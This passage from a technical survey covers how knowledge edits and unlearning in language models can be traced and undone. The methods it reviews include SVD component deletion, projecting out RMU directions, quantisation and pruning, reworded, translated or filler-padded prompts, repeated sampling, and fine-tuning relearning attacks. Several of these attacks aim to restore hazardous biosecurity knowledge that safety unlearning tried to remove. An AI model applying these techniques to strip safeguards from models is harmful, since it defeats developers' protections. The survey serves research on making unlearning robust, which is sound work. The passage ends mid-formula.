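The size of a weight change here is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. If a change of size 10 acts along one direction, its only nonzero singular value is 10. If a change of the same size is spread evenly over 100 directions, each of those singular values is 1. When the original matrix's largest singular value is 5, the concentrated change stands out, but the diffuse one is hard to see.

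Suppose a matrix stretches one direction by 2 and another by 1, and an edit adds 10 to the weaker one. The singular values are now 11 and 2, so the edited direction comes first in the SVD. Deleting that component removes the edit without requiring the original matrix, but it also deletes the original 1, so the repair isn't exact. If the edit had added only 0.5, the top component would be the untouched 2, and deleting it would damage the model and leave the edit in place.

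### Tracing and reversing rank-one edits

In *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs*, Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025) wanted a defence against people who plant false facts in open models and republish them. They assumed that the defender has the edited weights but not the originals, and does not know which fact was changed. ROME's rank-one edit has to represent the new answer very strongly for the model to prefer it. They therefore hypothesised that the edit would dominate the components of the edited matrix with the largest singular values.

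They tested this by comparing each component with ROME's actual update, using cosine similarity, where 1 means the same direction. In GPT-2 XL, the top component scored 0.98. In GPT-J, the top two scored 0.77 and 0.45. In Llama-3-8B, no component averaged more than 0.37, and the edit seemed to be spread over the first few components.

To reverse an edit, they deleted the top k components, without any training. They tried this on 310 CounterFact edits, one at a time, and counted a success when the model's next token after the reversal matched the original model's. The table also gives the KL divergence, which measures how far the model's next-token probabilities are from the original's and is zero when they are identical.

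| Model | Reversed, k = 1 | Best reversal rate | Edit still present at best k | KL divergence, edited | KL divergence, k = 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 87.1% | 94.5% (k = 11) | 1.3% | 6.04 | 0.01 |
| GPT-J | 32.3% | 80.0% (k = 14) | 2.3% | 11.57 | 0.22 |
| Llama-3-8B | 5.5% | 80.0% (k = 15) | 6.5% | 10.07 | 0.60 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 31.9% | 62.9% (k = 13) | 26.1% | 8.99 | 1.53 |

The reversal restored much more than the top token, at least on prompts about the edited facts. On six tests of general language ability, Llama-3-8B did about as well after the deletion as before it.

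But matching one token is a lenient test. The original Llama-3-8B continued "Tim Tebow plays" with "for the New York Mets", and the repaired model continued it with "for the New York Jets", which counts as a success because both begin with "for". In other cases the edit disappeared but the old answer did not return. The original model gave Doug Paisley's citizenship as Canadian, the edit changed it to Belgian, and the repaired model named the United States.

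It is also unclear where the model stored the old answers, which ROME had not removed. Youssef and colleagues suggest that the smaller singular components still encode them, but ROME edits only one matrix, so other layers might supply them. Deleting up to 15 top components from an unedited GPT-J matrix seldom changed how the model continued ordinary text, so those components may not matter much when there is no edit. The 16 versions of the model produced an average of 1.37 different continuations per passage, compared with 2.46 when the matrix contained an edit. A defender could use this difference to detect tampering.

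Youssef and colleagues also trained part of the model to predict the planted answer from the edited matrix alone, with 91% to 99% accuracy for ROME edits. If the edit was meant to erase a fact, the planted answer might just be an end-of-text token, so recovering it would reveal little about the fact. Reversing the edit is a bigger threat to erasure. An edit that replaces "Bergen" with an end-of-text token has the same form as one that replaces it with "Turin", so it should be about as reversible, although the experiments covered only edits that planted false facts.

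Edits by other methods were harder to undo. MEMIT, which spreads its change over several layers, had a best reversal rate of 55% on Qwen2.5-7B and 75% on Mistral-7B. AlphaEdit keeps its changes to directions that other facts hardly use, which makes them less prominent. Reversing its edits worked 81% of the time on GPT-2 XL and 64% on Llama-3-8B, but this required deleting 475 components from each edited matrix in GPT-2 XL and 2,162, more than half, in Llama-3-8B. Tracing had an accuracy below 3% on AlphaEdit. A defender without the original model can't measure the reversal rate, and so has to guess how many components to delete. For ROME, 15 is a safe guess on all four models, but no comparable number is available for AlphaEdit.

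### Reversal with more information

In *One Mask to Rule Them All*, Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026) looked for structure shared by edits of different facts. Using facts whose original answers they knew, they trained a single mask that zeroes 4.5% to 15.3% of an edited matrix's weights. On new facts, the mask made the original answer more likely than the planted one for 68% to 82% of edits, across ROME and MEMIT on three models. When they kept the mask in place during editing, ROME's success rate fell from 98% to 38%.

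They conclude that these edits suppress old facts by making later attention layers respond too strongly to the edited signal. The mask removed the spikes in those layers' contributions, while most later MLPs behaved much as before. But the mask also deletes whatever the original matrix stored at the same positions. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the model as a whole still contains the fact, but weaker evidence that the edited matrix does.

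In *Selective Knowledge Edit Reversal via Gated Singular Vector Shrinkage*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) reverse chosen edits while trying to preserve the others. They shrink individual entries of the leading singular vectors instead of deleting whole components. After making 100 ROME edits to Llama-3-8B, they reversed 50. Agreement with the original model on those 50 rose from 28% to 76%, and the model kept its edited output for 84% of the others. With MEMIT, agreement rose only from 21% to 59%, and the model kept 55% of the other edits. The method needs a list of the facts to restore, but an attacker looking for a particular deleted fact would have one.

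Anyone who kept an earlier release can subtract its weights from the edited model's and recover the edit exactly. *Reverse-Engineering Model Editing on Language Models* (Sun, Luo and colleagues, 2026) shows that the rank of this difference generally equals the number of edited facts. Its rows also identify the subjects. In ROME's formula, for instance, every row is a multiple of a vector calculated from the subject's key. Given a list of candidates, the attack found more than 99% of the edited subjects in Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The earlier release already contains the deleted facts, but the attack also reveals which people or topics somebody wanted to hide. Sun and colleagues propose disguising the real subjects by adding decoys to the update.

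### Redirected activations in LUNAR and RMU

Gradient descent can also produce a weight change with a simple structure. LUNAR, introduced in *LLM Unlearning via Neural Activation Redirection* (2025), makes questions from the forget set produce activations like those the model has when it cannot answer. According to *Extracting Forgotten Prompts from Targeted Unlearned Models* (2026), LUNAR trains only one MLP down-projection, and its target for each forget-set input is the old activation plus a fixed vector r.

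If the weight change added exactly r for some keys and nothing for all others, its output would always lie along r, and its rank would be one. A later test on Llama-2-7B found that LUNAR's change was nearly rank one. After LUNAR was used to remove a set of invented contracts, the model answered only about 5% of questions about them correctly. Cancelling the main direction of the change brought back every answer. Estimating that direction without the original weights still recovered 45%. The test covered only one model and one synthetic dataset, but LUNAR had clearly hidden the contracts instead of deleting them.

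RMU (Representation Misdirection for Unlearning), the method from Li and colleagues that pushes hidden states for the forget set towards a random direction, keeps one random unit vector u fixed while training the model to minimise

‖a′ − cu‖² on the forget set and ‖a′ − a‖² on the retain set.

Here a is the original hidden state at a chosen layer, a′ is the new one, and c is a large constant. The trained model in effect adds a large vector along u whenever the text is hazardous, and the later layers produce gibberish from the result.

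In 2024, researchers projected this direction out of a Zephyr-7B model that had been trained with RMU, using one direction for biology and another for cybersecurity. The model became coherent again and regained about 71% of the accuracy it had lost on WMDP's biosecurity questions and 45% of what it had lost on the cybersecurity questions.

The rest of the knowledge may still be in the weights. One possible explanation for the incomplete recovery is that RMU changed neurons that used to supply the knowledge so that they write along u instead, in which case projecting out u would silence them without restoring their old output. The researchers suggested this, but their first checks were inconclusive. Another possibility is that the knowledge survives in a form that one projection cannot reach. A 2026 comparison of recovery probes supports this second explanation, at least in part. In a Llama-3-8B-Instruct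 model treated with RMU, projection raised biosecurity accuracy from 28.0% to 53.9%, while fine-tuning on school maths raised it to 69.5%, compared with 73.2% in the original model. Maths problems don't teach biosecurity, so most of what the projection missed was probably still in the weights.

The comparison covered six unlearned versions of the same model. Projection recovered 57% of the lost accuracy for RMU, 61% for a variant called ILU-RMU, 64% for NPO and 19% for IDK-AP, which trains the model to say "I don't know". GradDiff and an NPO variant showed no confirmed recovery. Removing random directions had no significant effect, so the gains did not come from disturbing the model in general.

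Removing the direction that controls refusals in ILU-RMU also brought back no measurable biosecurity knowledge, although it cut the model's refusal rate on harmful requests from 98% to zero. The confidence interval ruled out a gain of more than 1.4 percentage points, so the model was not just declining to answer.

Multiple-choice scores also exaggerated some of the gains. The NPO model produced incoherent text whatever the question, so its 64% result is weak evidence of usable knowledge. For RMU and ILU-RMU, the model's explanation supported only 40% to 47% of a sample of newly correct answers, compared with 60% to 63% of answers that were correct both before and after the projection.

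### Answers that return after compression

Developers often compress a model before deploying it. Quantisation rounds each weight to one of a small number of allowed values, so it takes up perhaps 4 bits instead of 16. Magnitude pruning sets the smallest weights to zero. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2024), which treats quantisation as a routine step rather than an attack, found that it can restore supposedly forgotten knowledge. This is unusually clear evidence that the knowledge was still in the model, because compression uses no examples from the forget set and so can't teach the model the answers.

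A later replication used TOFU's fictional authors and included a reference model not trained on the authors to be forgotten. The reference model gave the correct answers an average probability of 10.4%, compared with 99.2% for a model trained on all the authors. The table shows the same measure for three unlearned versions of Llama-3.1-8B.

| Method | Uncompressed | 8-bit | 4-bit | 20% pruned | 30% pruned |
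|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GradDiff | 2.8% | 3.3% | 67.2% | 97.9% | 93.8% |
| SimNPO | 8.8% | 9.6% | 21.0% | 33.3% | 93.5% |
| RMU | 6.7% | 8.3% | 64.9% | 96.3% | 94.0% |

All three models seemed to have less knowledge than the reference model before compression, but after 30% pruning they had nearly as much as they would have had without the edits.

*Open-MMUnlearning* (2026) recommends checking whether answers to matched control questions improve by a similar amount, since compression might affect the model in general. Pruning 20% of GradDiff's weights raised its general score from 0.465 to 0.637, so it repaired some broader damage too. But general repair could not supply the details of invented biographies unless the weights contained them.

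*QUAIL* (2026) attributes the effect of quantisation to rounding. If the allowed values are 0.1 apart, then 0.31 and 0.33 both become 0.3, and a change of 0.02 vanishes. For a weight at a random position between allowed values, this happens 80% of the time. The other 20% of the time, the change grows to 0.1, so the average change over many weights stays the same. Rounding therefore explains why most weights revert, but it doesn't fully explain why the old behaviour returns. The replication offers some support for *QUAIL*'s account, since SimNPO changed weights at least twice as much as the other methods did and its unlearning best survived 4-bit quantisation.

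Some unlearning methods resist quantisation. In tests of *KUDA* (2026), forgetting mostly survived 8-bit and 4-bit quantisation on MUSE and WMDP. *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction* (2026) reports less recovery at 4 bits with a method that perturbs about 0.1% of the parameters.

All three methods in the replication train by gradient descent, so the results apply to projection edits only by analogy. A rank-one edit with singular value s changes a typical entry of an m × n matrix by about s/√(mn). For a down-projection in the largest GPT-2, √(mn) is 3,200, so an edit with a singular value of 3.2 changes a typical entry by about 0.001. Rounding to 4 bits could erase most of those changes. A stronger edit would be more likely to survive rounding, but its larger singular value would make it easier to find and delete.

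## Recovering erased knowledge by prompting

Someone who can only send prompts to an edited model can sometimes recover erased knowledge by rewording the question, because an edit constrains the model only on inputs like those the editor used. A least-squares edit guarantees new values only for the keys it was given, so a reworded question about Orla Venn that produces a different key may still get "Bergen" from the same layer. Edits trained by gradient descent have no explicit list of keys, but their training examples limit them in much the same way.

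The form of the answer also matters. An edit that lowers the logit of "Bergen" does not directly affect the logit of "B", so the model may still pick the right letter if Bergen is option B in a multiple-choice question.

### Forgetting that depends on the question format

*LLM Unlearning Should Be Form-Independent* (Ye, Zhang and Wu, 2025) introduces a benchmark called ORT to measure this effect. It tests knowledge of 200 famous people in four formats: direct questions, fill-in-the-blank sentences, multiple choice, and questions that the model must answer one character at a time. When the model spells out an answer, it has to use different tokens from those in the training text.

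The table shows how much each method lowered the probability of the correct answer in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, relative to its value before unlearning. Refusal tuning trains the model to answer "I don't know", and DPO (direct preference optimisation) trains it to prefer a refusal over its original answer. ROCR is a rank-one edit that Ye and colleagues propose.

| Method | Direct question | Blank | Multiple choice | Spelled out |
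|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 42.5% | 49.0% | 20.0% | 14.6% |
| NPO | 46.8% | 53.4% | 19.6% | 17.3% |
| Refusal tuning | 58.1% | 34.0% | 5.7% | 19.2% |
| DPO | 48.9% | 27.3% | 4.4% | 11.6% |
| ROCR | 71.5% | 59.6% | 24.5% | 28.7% |

Refusal tuning and DPO trained on question-and-answer pairs and worked best on direct questions. Gradient ascent and NPO trained on ordinary prose, so their effects carried over to fill-in-the-blank prompts but much less to letters or spelled-out answers.

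The multiple-choice column slightly understates the methods' effect. The correct letter had a probability of 71.5% before unlearning, and a model that knew nothing would still give it about 25%, so the largest relative reduction to expect is about 65%. ROCR achieved a little over a third of that, and refusal tuning less than a tenth.

A large reduction can also come from general damage to the model. On Mistral-7B, NPO lowered the probability of spelled-out answers by 79.5%, but it also lowered that probability by 71.6% for people the model was supposed to remember.

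### Redirecting a name

ROCR (Rank-One Concept Redirection) makes the model treat one person's name as another's. To redirect Stephen King to Donald Trump, it averages the MLP activations at the end of King's name over five sentences to get a key. It also averages the hidden states at the end of each name to get h_f for King and h_t for Trump. It then applies AlphaEdit's null-space update for a single fact, with h_t − h_f as the intended change in the value. ROCR therefore takes the new value from the model's hidden states instead of finding it by gradient descent. One edit takes 21 seconds, compared with up to 40 minutes for DPO.

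An edit at the name should carry over between formats because each token in these models attends only to itself and earlier tokens, so the key at "Venn" depends only on the name and the text before it. "Orla Venn's home town is" and "Orla Venn grew up in the city of" therefore produce the same key at that token, and the same edited value. Text placed before the name can change the key, and a question that identifies her only by her books may not produce that key at all.

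ROCR did best in every column of the table and lowered no score for retained people by more than 7.8%. After the edit, the model still gave the correct letter a probability of 54% in multiple-choice questions. One possible reason is that the options include the answer. The name of a King novel has its own key, which the edit did not target, and the model may be able to connect the novel to King.

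The redirected model also states falsehoods as fact. When Ye and colleagues asked for the title of King's first published novel, it answered "The Art of the Deal", and in another answer it described King as "later known as Donald Trump". Someone who had asked a company to delete their data might find false statements like these no better than the data being kept.

### A low-rank update that one change of prompt defeated

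Gandikota, Feucht and colleagues (2024), in *Erasing Conceptual Knowledge from Language Models*, introduced ELM (Erasure of Language Memory), which trains a low-rank update to make a model write about a subject as a novice would. The original model first predicts each next token x three times: normally, after an introduction saying that the writer is an expert, and after one saying that the writer is a novice. The edited model then learns to match

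P_target(x) ∝ P(x) · (P(x | novice) / P(x | expert))^η.

Suppose a technical term has a probability of 40% normally, 60% for an expert and 10% for a novice, and only one other token is possible. With η = 1, the target probability of the term is about 5%. The experiments used η = 500, which makes the target probability practically zero. Other parts of the training loss preserve the model's behaviour on other text and, in smaller models, keep its writing fluent. The update has rank 4 and changes only layers 4 to 7 of Zephyr-7B.

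ELM looked thorough in the original tests. Zephyr's accuracy on WMDP's biosecurity questions fell from 64.4% to 29.7%, and linear probes did little better than guessing at any layer. An automated search for text that would make the model discuss the erased subject failed after 5,000 steps, but the same search succeeded within 200 steps on the unedited model. Gandikota and colleagues acknowledge that they evaluated ELM only in English.

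In *Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods*, Jang, Hossain and colleagues (2025) tested eight unlearning methods on the Zephyr, Mistral and Llama 3 model families. They rewrote the biosecurity questions as conversations or poems, translated them, removed or replaced technical terms, and put irrelevant filler text in front of them. Most of these changes had little effect. But with filler text in one language, the ELM version of Zephyr answered 57.3% of the questions correctly. It had scored about 30% without the filler, and the original model scored 66.5%, so the filler recovered about three-quarters of the lost accuracy.

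All eight methods were tried on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, so their results can be compared directly. The last column shows scores on a 100-question version of MMLU, so differences of a few points there mean little.

| Method | Ordinary questions | With the same filler | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| ELM | 32.5% | 54.7% | 58.1% |
| RMU | 27.3% | 27.6% | 53.3% |
| RMU with adversarial training | 30.0% | 27.7% | 50.1% |
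| TAR | 27.1% | 31.0% | 49.6% |
| GradDiff | 27.4% | 24.8% | 45.6% |
| PB&J | 32.3% | 32.2% | 61.2% |
| Representation rerouting | 32.4% | 32.3% | 58.5% |
| RepNoise | 25.3% | 24.7% | 37.2% |

The score for TAR, which aims to make it hard to undo unlearning by tampering with the weights, rose by only four points, and the score for RMU barely changed. Some of the methods that resisted prompting may have done so partly by damaging the model. RepNoise has the lowest score on biosecurity, but also by far the lowest on general knowledge.

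Unlike the introductions that revived old facts in edited models by mentioning them, the filler contained nothing about biology, so it could not have supplied the answers. ELM's weights must still have contained much of the knowledge. Probes on ELM's hidden states also became much more accurate when the filler was present. The update had therefore stopped the model from retrieving the knowledge on ordinary prompts. The earlier probes found little because they tested only the hidden states those prompts produced, which contained little of the knowledge.

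Jang and colleagues do not know why this filler works, but suggest that the way it splits into tokens may disrupt the suppression. ELM's training passages were short, so a question after a long foreign preamble may be too unlike them to trigger the edit.

### Refusing the format or not knowing the answer

A model can fail a multiple-choice test by not answering with a letter, so Jang and colleagues scored each question in two ways. Output scoring uses the token the model produces and accepts only A, B, C or D. Logit scoring takes whichever of those four letters has the highest logit, even if another token has a higher one.

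Suppose the token "I", which might begin a refusal, has a logit of 9, while B has 6 and the other letters have 3. Output scoring, which reads the generated text, finds no answer, but logit scoring, which compares only the letters, picks B. If logit scoring gives high accuracy over many such questions, the answers are still in the model, but it doesn't output them in this format. If accuracy is about 25%, which is chance for four options, the ranking of the letters contains no useful information.

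The RMU version of Zephyr gave a valid letter on only 37% of questions, and 39% of those answers were correct. On the remaining questions, logit scoring gave 25.2% accuracy, which is close to chance, so the model's badly formatted replies were not masking correct answers. The 39% accuracy may mean that RMU left some knowledge intact, or that the model responded normally to questions that seemed less hazardous.

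Logit scoring can't detect knowledge that shows up only in free-form answers, which is where the generative probes described earlier recovered more from RMU.

### Other languages and scripts

RMU does worse when the prompts cover more languages. Skow, Chaudhari and colleagues (2026), in *Linguistic Loopholes in LLM Unlearning*, fine-tuned models on invented and other benchmark facts in one language, unlearned them in that language, and then asked about them in up to 173 other combinations of language and script. They measured what remained as

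R = (p_unlearned − p_reference) / (p_fine-tuned − p_reference),

where p is the average probability of the correct answer and the reference model never saw the facts. If the three probabilities are 30% after unlearning, 50% before it and 10% for the reference, then R is 50%.

By this measure, RMU removed all access to the facts in the language used for unlearning. When both question and answer were in another language, it removed 63.5% of the access on average, and at least 90% in only 18% of those languages. In the worst language, 75.4% remained. The absolute amounts are often small, because learning facts in one language had raised the probability of answers in others by only about nine percentage points on average.

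Changing the script can recover an unlearned answer even within one language. In one example, unlearning with questions in romanised Hindi cut the probability of the answer from 53.8% to under 0.1%. For the same question in the usual Hindi script, the probability fell only from 98.4% to 95.5%.

Some low-rank updates have resisted prompting better. Ju, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Null-Space Constrained Low-Rank Adaptation for Response-Specified Large Language Model Unlearning*, train a model to refuse while confining the update to directions that the model hardly uses on retained text. Accuracy on WMDP's biosecurity questions fell from 63.6% to 27.3%, stayed below 25% in three other languages, and reached at most 26.6% when the researchers wrapped the questions in common types of jailbreak prompt. But on TOFU, a statistical test could still easily distinguish the edited model from one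 that never saw the forgotten authors.

### Asking the same question many times

An attacker may not even need to change the prompt. Most of the scores in unlearning papers come from greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely token, while chatbots usually sample from the probabilities. Suppose an edited model gives "Turin" a probability of 60%, "Oslo" 35% and "Bergen" 5%. Greedy decoding says "Turin" every time. But the chance that "Bergen" appears at least once in k independent samples is

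1 − (1 − 0.05)^k,

which is 64% for 20 samples and 96% for 64. The attacker still has to work out which of the three towns is right, though that is easy for something like a password.

Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *Leak@k*, define a measure for this risk. If S₁ to S_k score how much each of k samples reveals, from 0 to 1, then

leak@k = E[max(S₁, …, S_k)],

the expected score of the most revealing sample. To estimate it, they draw 200 samples and average over every possible group of k. If 10 of the 200 are correct, for instance, a random group of 20 contains at least one correct answer 66% of the time.

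For longer answers, the first sensitive token is often the main obstacle. Once the model samples it, the rest can become very likely. Leakage also depends on the sampling settings. Top-p sampling keeps only the most likely tokens, up to a total probability p. With p = 0.2, the model in the example would answer "Turin" every time. In the experiments, raising p generally increased leakage more than raising the temperature, which flattens the probabilities.

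These are the results for Llama-3.2-1B on TOFU, using a separate model to judge whether each reply implied the correct answer:

| Model | 1 sample | 16 samples | 128 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 28.8% | 72.3% | 88.6% |
| GradDiff | 26.1% | 65.3% | 83.5% |
| NPO | 20.6% | 55.8% | 74.5% |
| RULE-GradDiff | 0.1% | 1.1% | 4.1% |
| Retrained without the forget set | 16.9% | 44.7% | 62.2% |

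The retrained model was not trained on the forgotten authors, yet at least one of its 128 replies was judged correct on 62.2% of questions. Much of NPO's 74.5% could therefore be lucky guesses. At 128 samples, however, NPO still kept almost half of the original model's advantage over the retrained model.

RULE repeatedly samples from the model during unlearning and adds the leaking replies to the forget set. The resulting model scores 4.1%, much lower than the retrained model, so it does not behave like a model that never saw the authors. It may still have information about the correct answers and use it to avoid them, or it may have learned to give replies that rarely answer the question.

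Multiple-choice results from repeated sampling also need careful interpretation, because random guessing among four options would hit the right one at least once in ten tries 94% of the time. On WMDP, however, the RMU version of Zephyr also leaked more with repeated sampling when it had to write free-form answers, as long as the sampling was random enough.

### How much a failed attack rules out

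If a prompt recovers a fact without supplying it, that proves the model still held the fact. A prompt's failure is much weaker evidence that the fact is gone, because a different prompt may succeed. For example, thousands of steps of automated prompt search failed to recover knowledge erased with ELM, but prompts containing irrelevant filler text did.

Averages over prompts can hide such failures. If one of ten paraphrases recovers Venn's home town, the average success rate is 10%, but an attacker needs only that one. *Learning What to Forget* (2026) therefore scores each fact by its most successful paraphrase. Even a perfect score covers only the paraphrases tested. If 20 prompts drawn at random from a large collection all fail, one can be 95% confident only that fewer than about 14% of the prompts in that collection would succeed, and this bound doesn't apply to kinds of prompts that the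 collection leaves out.

Failing to recover knowledge by prompting does not show that the weights lack it. None of the rewritten questions that Jang and colleagues tried on the RMU version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct raised its accuracy above 30%, but in the comparison of recovery probes described earlier, projecting out a single direction raised the accuracy of an RMU version of the same model to 53.9%.

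## Recovering erased knowledge by fine-tuning

Anyone who has downloaded an edited model can fine-tune it, but training it on the sentence "Orla Venn comes from Bergen" may teach it the fact again rather than recover knowledge that was still there. Measuring how fast the fact returns helps only a little, because if the edited model needs 20 training steps, the attacker still has to know how many steps a model without the fact would need.

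A fine-tuning attack is informative only if its training data could not have supplied the answers. The first relearning studies varied widely in how well they met this condition.

### Relearning studies from 2024

In *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*, Lo, Cohen and Barez (2024) fine-tuned DistilBERT, a small language model, to mark the names of people, places and other entities in text. They then ranked its neurons by how differently they responded to place names and to other words, and set the top half to zero. The model's F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed names and false ones, fell from 0.937 to 0.034. Two more passes through the training data raised it to 0.915. The representation of place names had partly moved to neurons in earlier layers, and the neurons that came to represent them tended to be ones that had responded to similar words before.

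However, the retraining data contained labelled place names, so the model may simply have relearned the task. It is also unclear how much pruning removed from the other models. In DistilGPT2, zeroing randomly chosen neurons did more damage than zeroing the same number chosen for place names, so the latter can hardly have been the most important neurons for the task.

In *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned versions of Zephyr-7B that no longer answered WMDP's biosecurity questions. They used only ten samples from the retain set, which covers general biology and has almost no connection to the erased knowledge. The versions had been trained with RMU, NPO or DPO, and DPO had only taught the model to refuse such questions. The original model scored 64.4% on these questions.

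| Method | Before fine-tuning | After ten samples | Share of lost accuracy regained |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 29.9% | 61.6% | 92% |
| NPO | 29.5% | 52.7% | 66% |
| DPO | 27.9% | 57.0% | 80% |

Ten passages of general biology cannot contain the answers to 1,273 specialised questions, so most of this knowledge must have been in the weights all along. RMU was even easier to undo than refusal training. All three models recovered fully with 1,000 samples, though a model is more likely to learn something relevant from that many.

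RMU can also be undone without any training. Łucki and colleagues compared the RMU model with the original, computed one direction for each layer and projected it out. Accuracy rose to 64.7%, which is a full recovery, whereas projecting out a single direction, as described earlier, gave only a partial one.

### Training on some facts and testing on others

Fine-tuning on ten unrelated samples is a weak attack, and an edit that survives it might still fail against a larger one. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) found a way to train on hundreds of the erased facts without revealing the test answers.

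Their definition of removal is strict. Suppose a model has to forget whether the World Health Organization began in 1948 or 1949. If Y is the true answer and θ′ stands for the weights after the edit, the edit has removed the fact only if

I(θ′; Y) = 0,

where I is mutual information. In other words, if history had gone the other way, the edited weights would look no different, apart from the randomness of training. The definition suits only facts that nobody could work out from other knowledge.

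Nobody can compute this quantity for a large model, so Deeb and Roger estimate it with an attack. They erase a set of independent facts, meaning that knowing all but one doesn't help in guessing the last. They split the set at random, fine-tune the edited model on one part, and test it on the rest.

Suppose an editor erases 500 such facts, including Venn's home town, and each fact has a question with four options. The attacker knows 400 of the answers, and Venn's is among the other 100. On those 100 questions, the original model gets 80 right and the edited model gets 30. The attacker fine-tunes the edited model on the 400 known answers and tests it on the other 100. If it gets 72 right, the weights must still have held most of the facts, because the model cannot have learned them from the training questions and guessing would get about 25 right, give or take four or five. If it gets about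 25, either the facts are gone or this attack could not recover them.

Training on some facts can bring back others when the edit suppresses all of them in the same way. If a model has learned to answer badly whenever a question resembles the forget set, training on the 400 questions can reverse this, which also improves its answers to the other 100.

Deeb and Roger summarise the outcome as

recovery rate = accuracy of the edited model after fine-tuning / accuracy of the original model after the same fine-tuning.

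Fine-tuning gives both models practice with the question format. If the original model still gets 80 questions right afterwards, the recovery rate in the example is 72/80, or 90%. This rate counts lucky guesses, so a model that had lost every fact would still score 25/80, or 31%. Subtracting the 25 correct guesses expected by chance from both numbers gives (72 − 25)/(80 − 25), or about 85%.

### What came back

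The researchers tested GradDiff, RMU and training on wrong answers, mainly on Llama-3-8B. They kept only edits that lowered the model's accuracy on retained questions by at most 5%. All three methods used plain statements of the facts, while the attack and the test used multiple-choice questions. In each run, the attacker trained the model on 628 questions and tested it on 157.

| Dataset | Content | How the model learned it | Recovery rate |
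|---|---|---|---|
| Years | Dates of 20th-century events, such as Juan Carlos I becoming King of Spain in 1975 | Pretraining | Above 88% |
| MMLU | Academic questions, with different subjects for training and testing | Pretraining | Above 88% |
| WMDP-Deduped | Biosecurity and cybersecurity questions | Pretraining | Above 88% |
| Random Birthdays | Invented people with random years of birth | Fine-tuning | Below 35% for GradDiff and wrong answers, high for RMU |

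The WMDP questions had to be filtered because they were not all independent of one another. For instance, two had nearly the same wording and were about the same program in the 2014 Jeep Cherokee. Filtering left 785 of the 3,260 questions on biology and cybersecurity.

Fine-tuning restored most of the dates even when Deeb and Roger strengthened RMU until accuracy on retained questions fell to 25%. They also recovered most of the lost accuracy in the RMU version of Zephyr that Li and colleagues had released.

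The researchers tried six learning rates, checked the model after each of six passes through the data, and reported the best accuracy on the test questions themselves, which slightly favours the attacker. In a control experiment, they took a model that had never seen the invented birthdays, fine-tuned it on some of them, and tested it on the others. Its best score was 31.2%, against 25% for guessing. Picking the best of many runs probably explains most of that difference, which is far too small to explain a return to nearly the original accuracy.

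Surviving fine-tuning at one learning rate is very weak evidence that a defence works, so the attack needs to search over many. RepNoise, a method designed to withstand fine-tuning, resisted some settings, but with a wide enough search the researchers got accuracy as high as when they fine-tuned the original model.

*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) uses the same design on the same dates and on WMDP. It compares models that had equal accuracy before the attack, because a 20-point gain means different things at different starting accuracies.

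### The corrected birthday result

The first version of the paper reported that fine-tuning recovered the birthdays too. A reviewer then asked about duplicate names, and Deeb and Roger found that a few invented people appeared in the dataset more than once with different years of birth. They replaced the duplicates and reran the experiments, and fine-tuning could no longer recover most of the birthdays after GradDiff or after training on wrong answers.

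A recovery rate below 35% shows little recovery, since guessing would produce at least 25%. It is surprising that a few duplicates made such a difference, and the correction note includes no explanation. The results for the other three datasets did not change.

Another experiment suggests that the attack can recover birthdays that are still in the weights. The researchers taught a model the birthdays by training only the first half of its layers, until it got 98% right. They then froze those layers and used GradDiff on the second half, so the birthdays were certainly still in the weights. To make the suppression selective, they required the model to keep answering about other invented people. Accuracy fell to 35% on the birthdays to be forgotten and stayed at 82% on the others. Fine-tuning on some of the forgotten birthdays quickly brought accuracy on the rest back to 83%.

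GradDiff left the birthdays recoverable when it could change only the later layers, and apparently removed most of them when it could change the whole model. The two experiments also used different retain sets, but the comparison suggests that any edit confined to a few layers may leave knowledge recoverable. RMU left the birthdays recoverable even in the main experiment, which fits the earlier evidence that it mostly redirects hidden states and leaves much of the stored knowledge intact.

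### What this suggests about how models store facts

Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes fairly superficial changes, which are easy to reverse. A plausible extension is that a model stores more copies of a fact learned in pretraining than of one learned in fine-tuning. The year Juan Carlos became king appears in biographies, histories of Spain, timelines and quizzes, and a model that learns it in all those settings may have several routes from the question to the answer. An invented birthday appears in a few similar sentences during one short training run. If so, breaking one route would be enough to make the model forget the birthday, but it could still recall the year by another route.

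The experiment cannot establish this, because the birthdays are its only fine-tuned facts, and they differ from the other facts in more than being recently learned. They are also invented and unconnected to anything else the model knows. A model might store such isolated facts separately, so that training on some of them does not help recover the others. But exact dates of unrelated events are also fairly isolated, and they came back about as well as the academic questions did. Mixing invented birthdays into a pretraining corpus would separate the two explanations, as would fine-tuning a model on real facts that it did not yet know.

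Even so, the result supports the earlier concern that planted facts, such as those in *TOFU*'s fictional author profiles, are easier to remove than facts from pretraining. REVS fits the pattern, since on Llama-3-8B it scored much higher on planted social security numbers than on memorised email and web addresses.

*Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (2026) examines the weights directly, in networks where each concept is a logical clause. Erased clauses could return even when the researchers fine-tuned on other clauses. Training might have changed the weights at random until the clause became readable again, or related clauses might share structure, so that improving one repairs another. To test these explanations, the researchers compared the change made by fine-tuning with the difference between the erased and original weights. If erasure had moved two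 weights from (2, 1) to (0, 0), for example, a shift to (1, 0.5) would lie entirely along the line back to the original, while a shift to (1, −2) would be at a right angle to it. Nearly all of the measured change lay along that line, which favours shared structure over random change. It is unclear whether facts in a large language model behave like clauses in these networks.

### Relearning tests of low-rank edits

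All the methods in the held-out-facts test train the model by gradient descent, and none restricts its change to a few directions. There is much less evidence on low-rank edits.

Toufikuzzaman, Mousavi and Lee (2026), in *BLADE*, train a low-rank update with LoRA, a standard technique that freezes each weight matrix W₀ and learns a correction BA from two thin matrices. The ranks here are 8 and 16. For each token of the forget set, the method minimises

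max(0, 0.7 log V − H),

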